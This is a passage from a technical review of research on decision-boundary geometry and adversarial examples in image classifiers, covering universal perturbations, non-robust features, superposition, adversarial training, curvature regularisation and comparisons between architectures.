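Their analysis covers only two classes, so it doesn't directly apply to a chosen target class among many. For linear logits, though, the convex-hull rule for slices has a counterpart on a line. Along a direction $z$ in which images hardly vary, only the classes with the largest and smallest weights on $z$ have unbounded regions, one on each side of the image. Tilting along one direction therefore brings only a couple of wide regions close to the image, and bringing the other classes' regions close requires tilting along other directions.

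### Normals and curved directions that many images share

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the labels of most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain why such vectors exist using two models of the decision boundary. In both models, the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label has length 1 for every image.

The first model has flat boundaries. Suppose that the normals near different images lie almost entirely in a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions, with at least $1 - \xi$ of each normal's length inside it. Then some vector $v$ of length at most

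$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta(1 - \xi)}$$

changes the labels of at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the images when added or subtracted. Both signs are necessary because a flat boundary lies on only one side of an image. For a linear classifier with ten classes, the normals are differences between weight vectors and span nine dimensions. With $\xi = 0$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the limit is about 25. The important part is the growth with $\sqrt{m}$, since random noise must grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

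The normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so this limit is too loose to account for the short universal perturbations that researchers find. The second model therefore adds curvature. It assumes a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which the boundaries near nearly all images bend towards the image in most directions, with a strength of at least $\kappa$. A single vector of length at most

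$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

then changes the labels of at least a share $1 - \delta - \beta$ of the images, where $\beta$ is the share of directions in the subspace that fail the condition. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $m = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 6.6. Subtraction is no longer needed, because a boundary that curls around the image can be reached on either side.

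The proof also implies a way to construct perturbations, by drawing random vectors from the curved subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, using 100 CIFAR-10 training images to find the subspace. Random vectors from it changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. An earlier algorithm required at least 2,000 training images for a comparable result. Vectors drawn from the subspace of normals were less effective.

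The large number of possible vectors also explains why retraining against a few universal perturbations helps little. Two random draws from the subspace had a cosine below 0.1, so a network that resists one can still fail on another. The subspace is also partly shared between networks. Along directions computed for CaffeNet, the decision boundary of VGG-16 also mostly curved towards the image.

It remains uncertain whether curvature itself is the cause. Jetley and colleagues collected the shortest perturbations of many images and extracted their most common directions, without measuring curvature. These directions supported classification much as the curved directions did, so shared normals and shared curvature may be two measurements of the same structure.

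Both theorems concern untargeted errors, where any changed label counts as a success. They are consistent with a universal perturbation sending all images to the same class or to different ones, so they do not explain why, in practice, universal perturbations send most images to a small number of classes.

### Directions that belong to one class

To find directions tied to a particular class $c$, Jetley and colleagues perturbed images of other classes to the boundary with $c$, averaged the second derivatives of the logit difference over these points, and took the directions with the strongest average curvature. Moving far enough either way along a positively curved direction made the classifier label many kinds of images as $c$. Moving along a negatively curved direction made it label images of $c$ as something else, and moving along flat directions had no noticeable effect over a wide range.

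In one example, a faint pattern of diamond stripes made Network in Network label a deer "frog", and it did the same for most other images. The class score depended on the amount of the pattern almost independently of the rest of the image:

$$f_c(x) \approx G(u) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $u$ is the component of the image along the direction and $x_\perp$ is everything else. This explains the few dominant labels of universal perturbations, since a direction that raises one class's score for every image will usually end in that class.

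Jetley and colleagues suggest that the two signs work alike partly because contrast can be reversed in natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector must often ignore the sign of a pattern. Handwritten digits do not vary in this way, so networks trained on them may lack the symmetry.

Much of a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images also depends on these same directions. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the components of images along the most curved directions, a relatively small number of directions was often enough to preserve most of the accuracy. The flattest directions contributed little. Attacks confined to a subspace could succeed with small perturbations only if the subspace was useful for classification.

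Discarding the vulnerable directions should therefore lower accuracy, and it did in a test on ImageNet. Shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10% and the success rate of existing perturbations from 100% to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised their success rate to 88.30%, though their length was still only about 1.5% of the average image's.

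For targeted perturbations, this is more informative than either universal-perturbation theorem. A chosen class should be near if a short move along one of its own directions raises its logit enough, and its region should be wide along that direction. But the region ends wherever a third class responds more strongly to the same pattern. Let $s$ be the distance moved, and suppose

$$f_y = 0, \qquad f_t = -2 + 0.5s^2, \qquad f_r = -6 + s^2.$$

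The target $t$ overtakes the original class $y$ at $s = 2$, and the third class $r$ overtakes $t$ at $s = 2.83$. The target region on this line consists of two strips, each 0.83 wide, one on each side of the image. Without $r$, both strips would extend indefinitely.

Jetley and colleagues tested the class-by-class directions only on datasets of small images, where far fewer classes compete with the target than in ImageNet. Their results suggest that target regions in these datasets are wide along certain directions, but do not show whether all 1,000 ImageNet classes have such directions.

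### Faint features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) develop a similar idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it genuinely helps to predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse it. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $g$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$, and robustly useful if

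$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y\,g(x + \delta)\Big] > 0,$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

Such features can arise without any overfitting. Suppose every coordinate of a 32×32 colour image is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B. A single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, but the sign of the sum over all 3,072 identifies it 99.7% of the time. Lowering every coordinate by 0.1 turns an image of A into a typical image of B. The $L_2$ norm of that change is 5.5, while two images of the same class are about 78 apart.

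In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image towards a chosen wrong class, with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.5, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, almost every label in the new training set was wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the targets were random. When each class had one fixed target, so that the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, the accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

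At least some targeted perturbations contain patterns that also help identify the target class in real photographs. This helps explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since another network trained on the same kind of data can learn the same patterns. It also suggests that the boundary should be close for target classes that the network recognises partly by faint patterns that a small perturbation can add.

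Some adversarial examples do not fit this description. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others of the same design. Training on them did not teach a new network to classify ordinary images. The two results are compatible, since Ilyas and colleagues' result requires only that standard attacks often exploit real features. Nakkiran's perturbations may instead end in parts of one network's target region that other networks do not share.

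The account explains less about the width of a target region. If each class in the noise example had its own faint pattern, perpendicular to all the others, every wrong class would be equally near, and adding more of the target's pattern would never lead out of its region. To explain the closed target regions that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet, the account needs something more, such as third classes that respond to the same pattern or features that stop working when they become too strong.

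In *Hold Me Tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured the connection between features and distance to the boundary more directly. They searched for the shortest perturbation within separate groups of directions, such as bands of coarse or fine detail, and altered the training data to see whether the boundary moved in response. Networks remained largely insensitive to directions that did not help distinguish the training classes. In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) describes this as a strong bias of deep classifiers and argues that adversarial training uses it.

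This contradicts the version of boundary tilting based on overfitting, which predicts that the boundary is close even in some directions that carry no useful information. It also implies that each pair of classes has its own set of near directions. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" should be close along features that separate cats from dogs, and those features may be useless for reaching "ship". But a discriminative feature is not necessarily faint, so knowing that a feature separates two classes is not enough to predict how short the perturbation will be.

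### Features that share dimensions

Recent work has studied superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simple linear model that stores 1,000 features as random unit vectors in a layer of 100 dimensions and reads each one back with a dot product. The squared cosine between two such vectors averages 1/100. An $L_2$ perturbation of length $\epsilon$, spread over the input features in the best way, can therefore raise one chosen output by about

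$$\epsilon\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{999}{100}} \approx 3.3\,\epsilon.$$

Without overlap between features, the perturbation could change the chosen feature by at most $\epsilon$. About 91% of the perturbation's squared length goes into other features, so it may look unrelated to its target.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition in both these models and a ResNet-18. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) links the arrangement of overlapping features to which classes are easiest to confuse, in artificial models and in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

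Superposition cannot be the only cause. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled 99.9% of the time had no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features. The evidence from adversarial training is also ambiguous for large networks, because it changes many other things besides superposition.

The mechanism predicts that a target class will be near if its features overlap with many others that the attacker can adjust to raise the target's logit. The same overlap should make the target's region narrower, because those adjustments also raise the logits of classes other than the original and the target. Testing this on ImageNet would require measuring the overlaps and the widths of target regions in the same network, and comparing them class by class.

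### A boundary close to the image manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole image space. In their model, the decision boundary moves close to this surface almost everywhere early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A small perturbation away from the surface is therefore enough to cross the boundary, while one that stays on the surface must reach the edge of a dimple.

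In support of the model, they found that perturbations confined to an estimated manifold had to be much longer than those free to leave it. But the manifold's lower dimension confounds this comparison. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, confining perturbations to a random 100-dimensional subspace would already make the shortest one for a 32×32 colour image about 5.5 times as long. A fair test must therefore compare the manifold with random subspaces of the same dimension.

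The mislabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues are another difficulty for the view that adversarial perturbations mostly lead away from natural images, because it is not obvious why training on such perturbations would help a network recognise natural images. Shamir and colleagues answer that their model also allows a network trained on mislabelled adversarial images to classify most ordinary images correctly. The experiment alone therefore does not show which account is right. Learned features explain the result more simply, since the same patterns occur in the perturbations and in the test photographs.

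The dimpled manifold model is easiest to picture with two classes, one on each side of the surface. With 1,000 classes, it also needs a rule for how they divide the space away from the surface. There are enough perpendicular directions for every class to have a region nearby, but the basic model doesn't specify which regions are close or how far they extend, so it is mainly an account of untargeted errors.

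### What errors in noise imply about distance

Ford and colleagues connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes on noisy images. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and suppose that all misclassified points lie behind a flat boundary at distance $\rho$. Only the noise along the boundary's normal matters, so the error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \rho = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

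with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma = 0.05$ and 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, the boundary is only 0.12 away, much closer than a typical noisy copy. Nearby adversarial examples are therefore what one should expect from a network that makes occasional errors in noise.

Ford and colleagues found that this calculation gave roughly the right distance for many images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends it to boundaries that aren't flat. If a share $\mu$ of noisy copies falls in any region, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of that region. For a given $\mu$, the errors are farthest away when they fill a half-space.

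This still does not explain why networks make errors in noise. It is useful because error rates in noise are easy to measure, and a defence that leaves them unchanged is unlikely to have moved the boundary much. Paiton and colleagues also found many perpendicular adversarial directions, so the flat model is only approximate.

The calculation also works for a single target class, with $\mu$ as the share of noisy copies that receive the target label. The table gives the distance to a flat boundary for $\sigma = 0.05$.

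| Share of noisy copies with the target label | Distance to the target region |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.32 |
| 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.46 |

A target region can thus be close to an image even if noisy copies of the image almost never land in it. In this model, if 1% of noisy copies landed in the nearest class, about 1.5 in a trillion would land in a target three times as far away, as in Carlini and Wagner's averages.

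If third classes cut the target region down to a small patch at the same distance, its share would be even lower. A low share could therefore mean either a distant half-space or a small region nearby. Telling them apart requires a targeted search to find the distance, and then measuring how far the region extends beyond the point where the search enters it.

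## How class regions differ between architectures and training methods

Class regions may differ between convolutional networks and transformers, which process images differently, and between naturally and adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training is a harder task for a network. The explanations of nearby boundaries mostly treat all deep networks as one kind of classifier. Slices make these differences easy to see, but they do not directly show robustness, which is how far an attacker must move an image to change its label.

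### Planes through three training images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of slices across architectures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted the class regions on planes through three randomly chosen training images, extending each plot about a tenth beyond the images. The convolutional networks were VGG-19, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and three WideResNets of increasing width. The others were a small vision transformer, a fully connected network with five hidden layers, and MLP-Mixer, which splits the image into patches like a vision transformer but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

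They chose planes through photographs because planes through random images were almost blank. DenseNet labelled every image of random pixels "bird", and the transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". A theorem in the paper offers an explanation. If a network's output changes by at most $c$ per unit of $L_2$ distance, then for an image of random pixels it lies within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

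$$1 - \frac{c}{\pi t}\,e^{-2\pi t^2/c^2}.$$

For $t = c$ this is 99.94%. The theorem is useful only if $c$ is small, and nearby adversarial examples imply that it is large. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.12, $c$ is at least 3.75, which is too large to be useful because a probability can't vary by more than 1. The blank planes are therefore mainly an empirical finding. Noise images can still be close to a boundary, since Fort's multi-attacks worked as well on them as on photographs.

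In a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks had similar class regions. The transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked, and the fully connected network's regions were broken into many more fragments. Retraining from a different random starting point changed the regions less than changing the type of network did.

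### How often two networks agree

To measure this similarity, Somepalli and colleagues took 500 planes and 2,500 points in each. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks give the same label:

$$R(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{planes}}\left[\frac{\text{number of points with the same label}}{\text{number of points}}\right].$$

The paper calls its agreement score "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the number of points, which gives higher values. Agreement on 83.7% of points corresponds to an intersection over union of 72%.

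The table gives the score for pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting points, and the networks' test accuracy. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are standard training algorithms. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) can be added to either to favour parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss.

| Network | Score, Adam | Score, SGD | Score, SGD with SAM | Accuracy, SGD |
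|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

The convolutional networks had very similar class regions, whether or not they had shortcut connections. The regions of the transformer, the MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed from these and from each other. When a network was trained to imitate another network's outputs, its regions came to resemble the other network's in almost every pairing.

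Differences in accuracy complicate Somepalli and colleagues' conclusion that ResNet-18 and the transformer make similar predictions on test images but draw very different boundaries. ResNet-18 is right on 95.3% of test images and the transformer on 75.5%, so the two can agree on at most 80.2% of them. Their slices may differ partly because the transformer learned the task less well. The plane also passes through three training images, so any two networks that have fitted these images must agree at those points.

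The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) also compares architectures without using planes. It checks whether separate training runs of the same architecture give the same labels to ordinary test images and to altered versions, such as rotated or blurred ones. Four architectures ranked in the same order as in the slices, with the widest WideResNet the most consistent, followed by ResNet-18, the transformer and MLP-Mixer. The score therefore reflects more than the choice of plane, but it may measure how consistent predictions are rather than the shape of boundaries.

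### Fragmentation and width

For the second measure, Somepalli and colleagues counted the fragments (connected areas of a single label) in each plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes. If the logits were linear, every class region in a plane would be convex, so ten classes could produce at most ten fragments. A count above ten therefore means that the logits are not linear, but they can also be nonlinear when the count is ten or lower.

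One study varied the width of ResNet-18 by changing the number of filters in its layers, from a width parameter of 1 to the standard 64. It trained one set of networks on correct labels and another on data in which 20% of the labels were randomly wrong. For the networks trained with label errors, test error fell until width 4, rose to a peak at width 10 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit its training labels.

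Fragmentation peaked sharply at about the same width, and reproducibility dropped. Two networks of width 10 had many small regions, but in different places. Wide and very narrow networks had fewer regions, in more consistent places. With correct labels, the fragmentation peak was much smaller and came at about width 7.

To test whether the fragments were small islands around mislabelled training images, Somepalli and colleagues measured the average distance from each image to the edge of its region along ten random directions. Beyond width 10, this distance grew even for mislabelled images, although the test error was falling. In the slices, mislabelled images lay close to a boundary at width 10 and in the middle of their regions at width 64. The extra fragments were therefore mostly not needed to fit the wrong labels.

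### Do fragmented regions mean low robustness?

Somepalli and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their study gives no direct evidence on this. Distances along random directions are a poor substitute for adversarial distances. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, a flat boundary in this space is about 55 times as far away along a random line as it is at its nearest point. If the boundary also bends sharply towards the image in a few directions, the nearest point may be much closer while the random distances hardly change.

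A network can have smooth slices and still not be robust. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a naturally trained ResNet-18 classified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% after a 20-step attack that changed no coordinate by more than 8 brightness levels. In the width experiment, networks of this size had smooth, reproducible slices. The training details differed between the studies, but nothing suggests that longer natural training would have made the network robust.

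Both results can hold because the slices are sampled coarsely. If two photographs are about 14 apart and a slice has 50 points a side, neighbouring points are about 0.34 apart. For a naturally trained network, the nearest boundary to a CIFAR-10 image is typically just over 0.1 away, so it could fall between two grid points even if the plane contained the direction towards it.

Fragmentation near the interpolation threshold might coincide with lower robustness, since many small regions leave less room between each image and the nearest boundary. Testing this would require attacking the same networks at each width and comparing the shortest adversarial perturbations with the fragment counts.

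### How adversarial training moves the boundary

Adversarial training changes which patterns a classifier uses, as a linear classifier with two classes shows. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$ and the classifier's score $w \cdot x$. The worst perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ per coordinate lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the training loss becomes

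$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(y\,w \cdot (x + \delta)\big) = L\big(y\,w \cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

A coordinate whose average is $\pm m$, depending on the class, adds $|w_i|m$ to the score on average, but an adversarial perturbation can subtract $\epsilon|w_i|$, so using the coordinate helps only if $m > \epsilon$.

Suppose one coordinate of an image averages $\pm 1$, with the sign depending on the class, and another hundred average $\pm 0.05$, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its average and is right 86.8% of the time. An average image is then 1.25/6, or 0.21, from the boundary in $L_\infty$ norm. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the hundred weaker coordinates zero weight. Accuracy falls to 84.1%, and the distance rises to 1, almost five times as far.

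Deep networks also lose accuracy as their decision boundaries move farther from the images, and the boundaries change shape. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on unperturbed images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained them further on images perturbed with DeepFool, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN. Starting from a trained network isolates the effect of the perturbed images better than training two networks from scratch.

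In slices spanned by the boundary's normal and a random direction, the boundary was farther from the image and visibly flatter after the extra training. Paiton and colleagues measured the same two changes.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 still classified correctly when attacks could change each coordinate by up to 4 brightness levels.

| Network | Fast gradient sign method | DeepFool | Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 20 steps |
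|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After extra training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, the network still classified 38% of images correctly after an attack of one gradient step, but almost none after 20 steps. Afterwards, the single step was nearly as effective as the 20. This would be expected if the loss surface had become flatter, because a gradient computed at the image would then stay accurate farther away. Comparing two networks with a weak attack can therefore be badly misleading, because it underestimates the vulnerability of a naturally trained network far more than that of one with the extra training.

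### Training against curvature alone

To find out whether flatness causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their argument starts from a quadratic approximation of the loss $\ell$ around an image with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$:

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^\top H r.$$

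With two classes, the label changes when the loss reaches $\ln 2$. Let $c$ be the rise needed and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, assumed positive. A step of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, so the shortest perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

For $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the lower limit is 0.5 with no curvature, 0.23 with $\nu = 10$ and 0.09 with $\nu = 100$. Following the most curved direction gives an upper limit of the same form, with $\|g\|$ replaced by the size of the part of $g$ along that direction. The average cosine between $g$ and the most curved direction was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. With a cosine of 0.43 and $\nu = 10$, the lower and upper limits are 0.23 and 0.28, which is fairly tight if the quadratic approximation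 holds.

This is compatible with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Small changes to the input can add up across a linear function, and if the loss and gradient are held fixed, upward curvature brings the boundary even closer.

Their method, called CURE, adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. Computing all 3,072 eigenvalues for every image would be too slow, so the method compares gradients at two nearby points:

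$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x + hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2.$$

In practice, CURE chooses $z$ from directions already known to be strongly curved, rather than at random as in principle, because only a few eigenvalues are large. The step size $h$ must be large enough to cross some of the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions.

The next table compares networks on CIFAR-10. "Attacked" gives accuracy after 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit of 8 brightness levels.

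| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | WideResNet, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The paper calls CURE's robustness "on par with adversarial training", but CURE's accuracy under attack is 7.4 points lower than adversarial training's for ResNet-18 and 4.4 points lower for the WideResNet. The results still largely support the causal claim, since lowering curvature alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to 83–90% of what adversarial training achieved. All the accuracies under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could find more errors.

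CURE penalizes the curvature of the loss, which differs from the curvature of the boundary. Halving every logit leaves all class regions unchanged but changes the loss and its Hessian. Even a linear classifier has a curved cross-entropy loss, and with two classes all of that curvature lies along the gradient, perpendicular to the boundary. The high cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction suggests that CURE mainly affects how quickly the loss rises towards the boundary, although it may also flatten the boundary.

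CURE did not eliminate the need for adversarial training, but some adversarial training methods also keep the network nearly linear around each image. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), for example, does this to fix a failure of the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute.

### Correct at the full step, wrong at a shorter one

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation perturbs each training image with a single gradient step of the full permitted length. It can fail suddenly, when the network still resists the single step used in training but loses its resistance to attacks with many small steps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happens within about one pass through the training data.

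A simple curve shows what goes wrong. Let $s$ be the fraction of the full step, and suppose the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong one by

$$F(s) = 1 - 6s(1 - s).$$

The lead is 1 at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, so the network correctly classifies both the original image and the full-step image used in training. But the lead is negative between $s = 0.21$ and $s = 0.79$. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, the network misclassifies the image for steps of about 1.7 to 6.3 levels in the same direction.

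The 2021 paper tested steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length. In a robust network, longer steps cause more errors, but after catastrophic overfitting, shorter steps caused more. Slices spanned by two perturbation vectors agreed with these measurements. The paper suggests that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed training images, so that the network classifies them correctly.

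*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes the same distortion in the loss, which peaks in the middle of the permitted range. Its experiments divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the length of the loss gradient. Longer steps made the failure more likely, and images with small gradients made it less likely at a given step size. The paper on local linearisation calls the result decision boundary distortion, a name it takes from earlier work. Its slice for a network trained with single steps shows the distortion, while the network trained with local linearisation has a flatter loss and a larger correctly classified area.

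Detecting this failure is one of the best uses of a slice, because accuracy at the full step does not reveal it. A binary search between the original image and the full step would also miss it, since the label is correct at both ends.

### Architecture, data and training

The results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues roughly separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Switching from natural to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 43.7 points for ResNet-18 and 45.8 for the WideResNet. Switching from ResNet-18 to the WideResNet raised it by 0, 5.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the training. The WideResNet's advantage was larger on unaltered images, where its adversarially trained version was 7.9 points more accurate than ResNet-18's. Paiton and colleagues also found that training mattered more than architecture, but their CIFAR-10 comparison covered only two networks,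 both from the ResNet family.

Training data can also change the regions when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. In the width experiment, random label errors turned fairly smooth slices into fragmented ones near width 10. The training algorithm matters too. Replacing Adam with SGD and SAM raised ResNet-18's agreement with itself by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 8.6 points that separate ResNet-18 from the transformer under SGD. If a transformer and a convolutional network are trained with different methods on different datasets, effects of the data or training could therefore be mistaken for effects of the architecture.

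Vision transformers have a reputation for being more robust than convolutional networks. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) repeats this claim for networks with standard training, along with the explanation that transformers use higher-level features that generalise better. Reza and colleagues' searches on ImageNet are consistent with the claim, since the median untargeted perturbation for ViT was 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as for the three convolutional networks.

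Adversarial training has a larger effect than architecture. In Paiton and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, it increased the median distance to the boundary by a factor of about five or more. For targeted perturbations on ImageNet, ViT's advantage was smaller, a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, and those searches had not finished converging. The datasets differ, so these factors are only roughly comparable.

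A fair comparison of networks requires the same attack, the same training images (including any used for pretraining), the same data augmentation, and the same perturbation limit during adversarial training. Even then, the shared training procedure can suit one architecture better than another. Somepalli and colleagues used the same data and much the same procedure for all their networks, but the small transformer reached only 75.5% accuracy. Reporting each network's best result alongside its result under shared training would show how much of the gap between networks comes from the shared procedure.

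### Straight paths through a network

Harrington and colleagues' study uses the word curvature in a different sense. It concerns the path that a video traces through a network's internal representation, where each frame is a point. If $x_t$ is the representation of frame $t$, the curvature at that frame is the angle between successive changes:

$$v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

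A path through three frames at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees, and a path through equally spaced frames along a line turns by zero degrees. Earlier experiments suggested that natural videos follow straighter paths in human visual representations than in raw pixels.

Harrington and colleagues found that the adversarially trained image classifiers they tested, both convolutional networks and transformers, had straighter paths than their naturally trained counterparts. Most of the adversarially trained classifiers made the paths straighter than they were in the pixels, while a naturally trained ViT made them more curved. Among ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths also resisted attack better, though the plot for $L_2$ training covers only four limits on perturbation size, including zero.

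Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, rather than robustness in general, straightens paths. VOneNet begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex, and earlier work reports that it resists attack better than a standard convolutional network, but its paths became much more curved after the early layers. Removing the network's built-in random noise reduced this increase but did not eliminate it. Networks designed to withstand blurred or otherwise corrupted images did not have straighter paths either.

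The straightness of a video's path through a classifier's representation has a limited connection to class regions. One study measured classifiers at the layer just before the logits, which are linear functions of that layer. If a video's path there were perfectly straight, each label could appear in only one unbroken stretch of frames. In the study, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the correct label a steadier probability during videos than a naturally trained one did. Lower overall confidence could also reduce this variation, so steadier probabilities need not mean fewer changes of label. Consecutive frames can also be much farther apart than an image and its nearest boundary, so a straight path is no evidence that the boundary near any single frame is flat or distant.

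### Ranking two networks by their slices

A slice can rank two networks wrongly even if both pictures show exactly the same plane. Suppose network A has a flat boundary 0.2 from an image and network B has one 0.1 away, with a cosine of 0.1 between their normals. In a slice along A's normal and a random direction, A's boundary appears at 0.2 and B's at

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 1.$$

Network B is half as robust as network A, but it looks five times as robust in a slice along A's normal. In a slice along B's normal, A looks 20 times as robust as B. The plane defined by the two networks' shortest perturbations contains both normals, so it would show the true distances to both decision boundaries.

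This removes the bias for one image, but one image is too few to compare two networks. If network A's boundary is farther away for 60% of images, a single correctly drawn slice ranks the networks wrongly 40% of the time, while a majority over 100 independent images ranks them wrongly only about 2% of the time. A comparison therefore needs both the slices and the distribution of shortest perturbations over many images, with the perturbations found separately for each network and preferably by more than one attack.

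The ranking can also change with the size of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues report that the naturally trained ResNet-50 classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 90.83% for the adversarially trained one. With perturbations of length 0.1 along the first adversarial direction, accuracy fell to 51.43% for the naturally trained model and 86.29% for the adversarially trained one. A comparison should therefore report accuracy on unaltered images and at several perturbation lengths, including lengths below the training limit, where catastrophic overfitting would show.

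Even complete untargeted results cannot establish which of two networks is more robust to perturbations toward a chosen target class. For example, an image could be at distance 0.2 from the nearest wrong class and 0.5 from the target in network A, but at distances 0.1 and 1 in network B. A would then be more robust to untargeted perturbations, and B to perturbations toward the target. Ranking the networks for that target requires a targeted search on each, and comparing the shapes of their target regions requires measuring the regions' widths beyond the points where the searches reach them.
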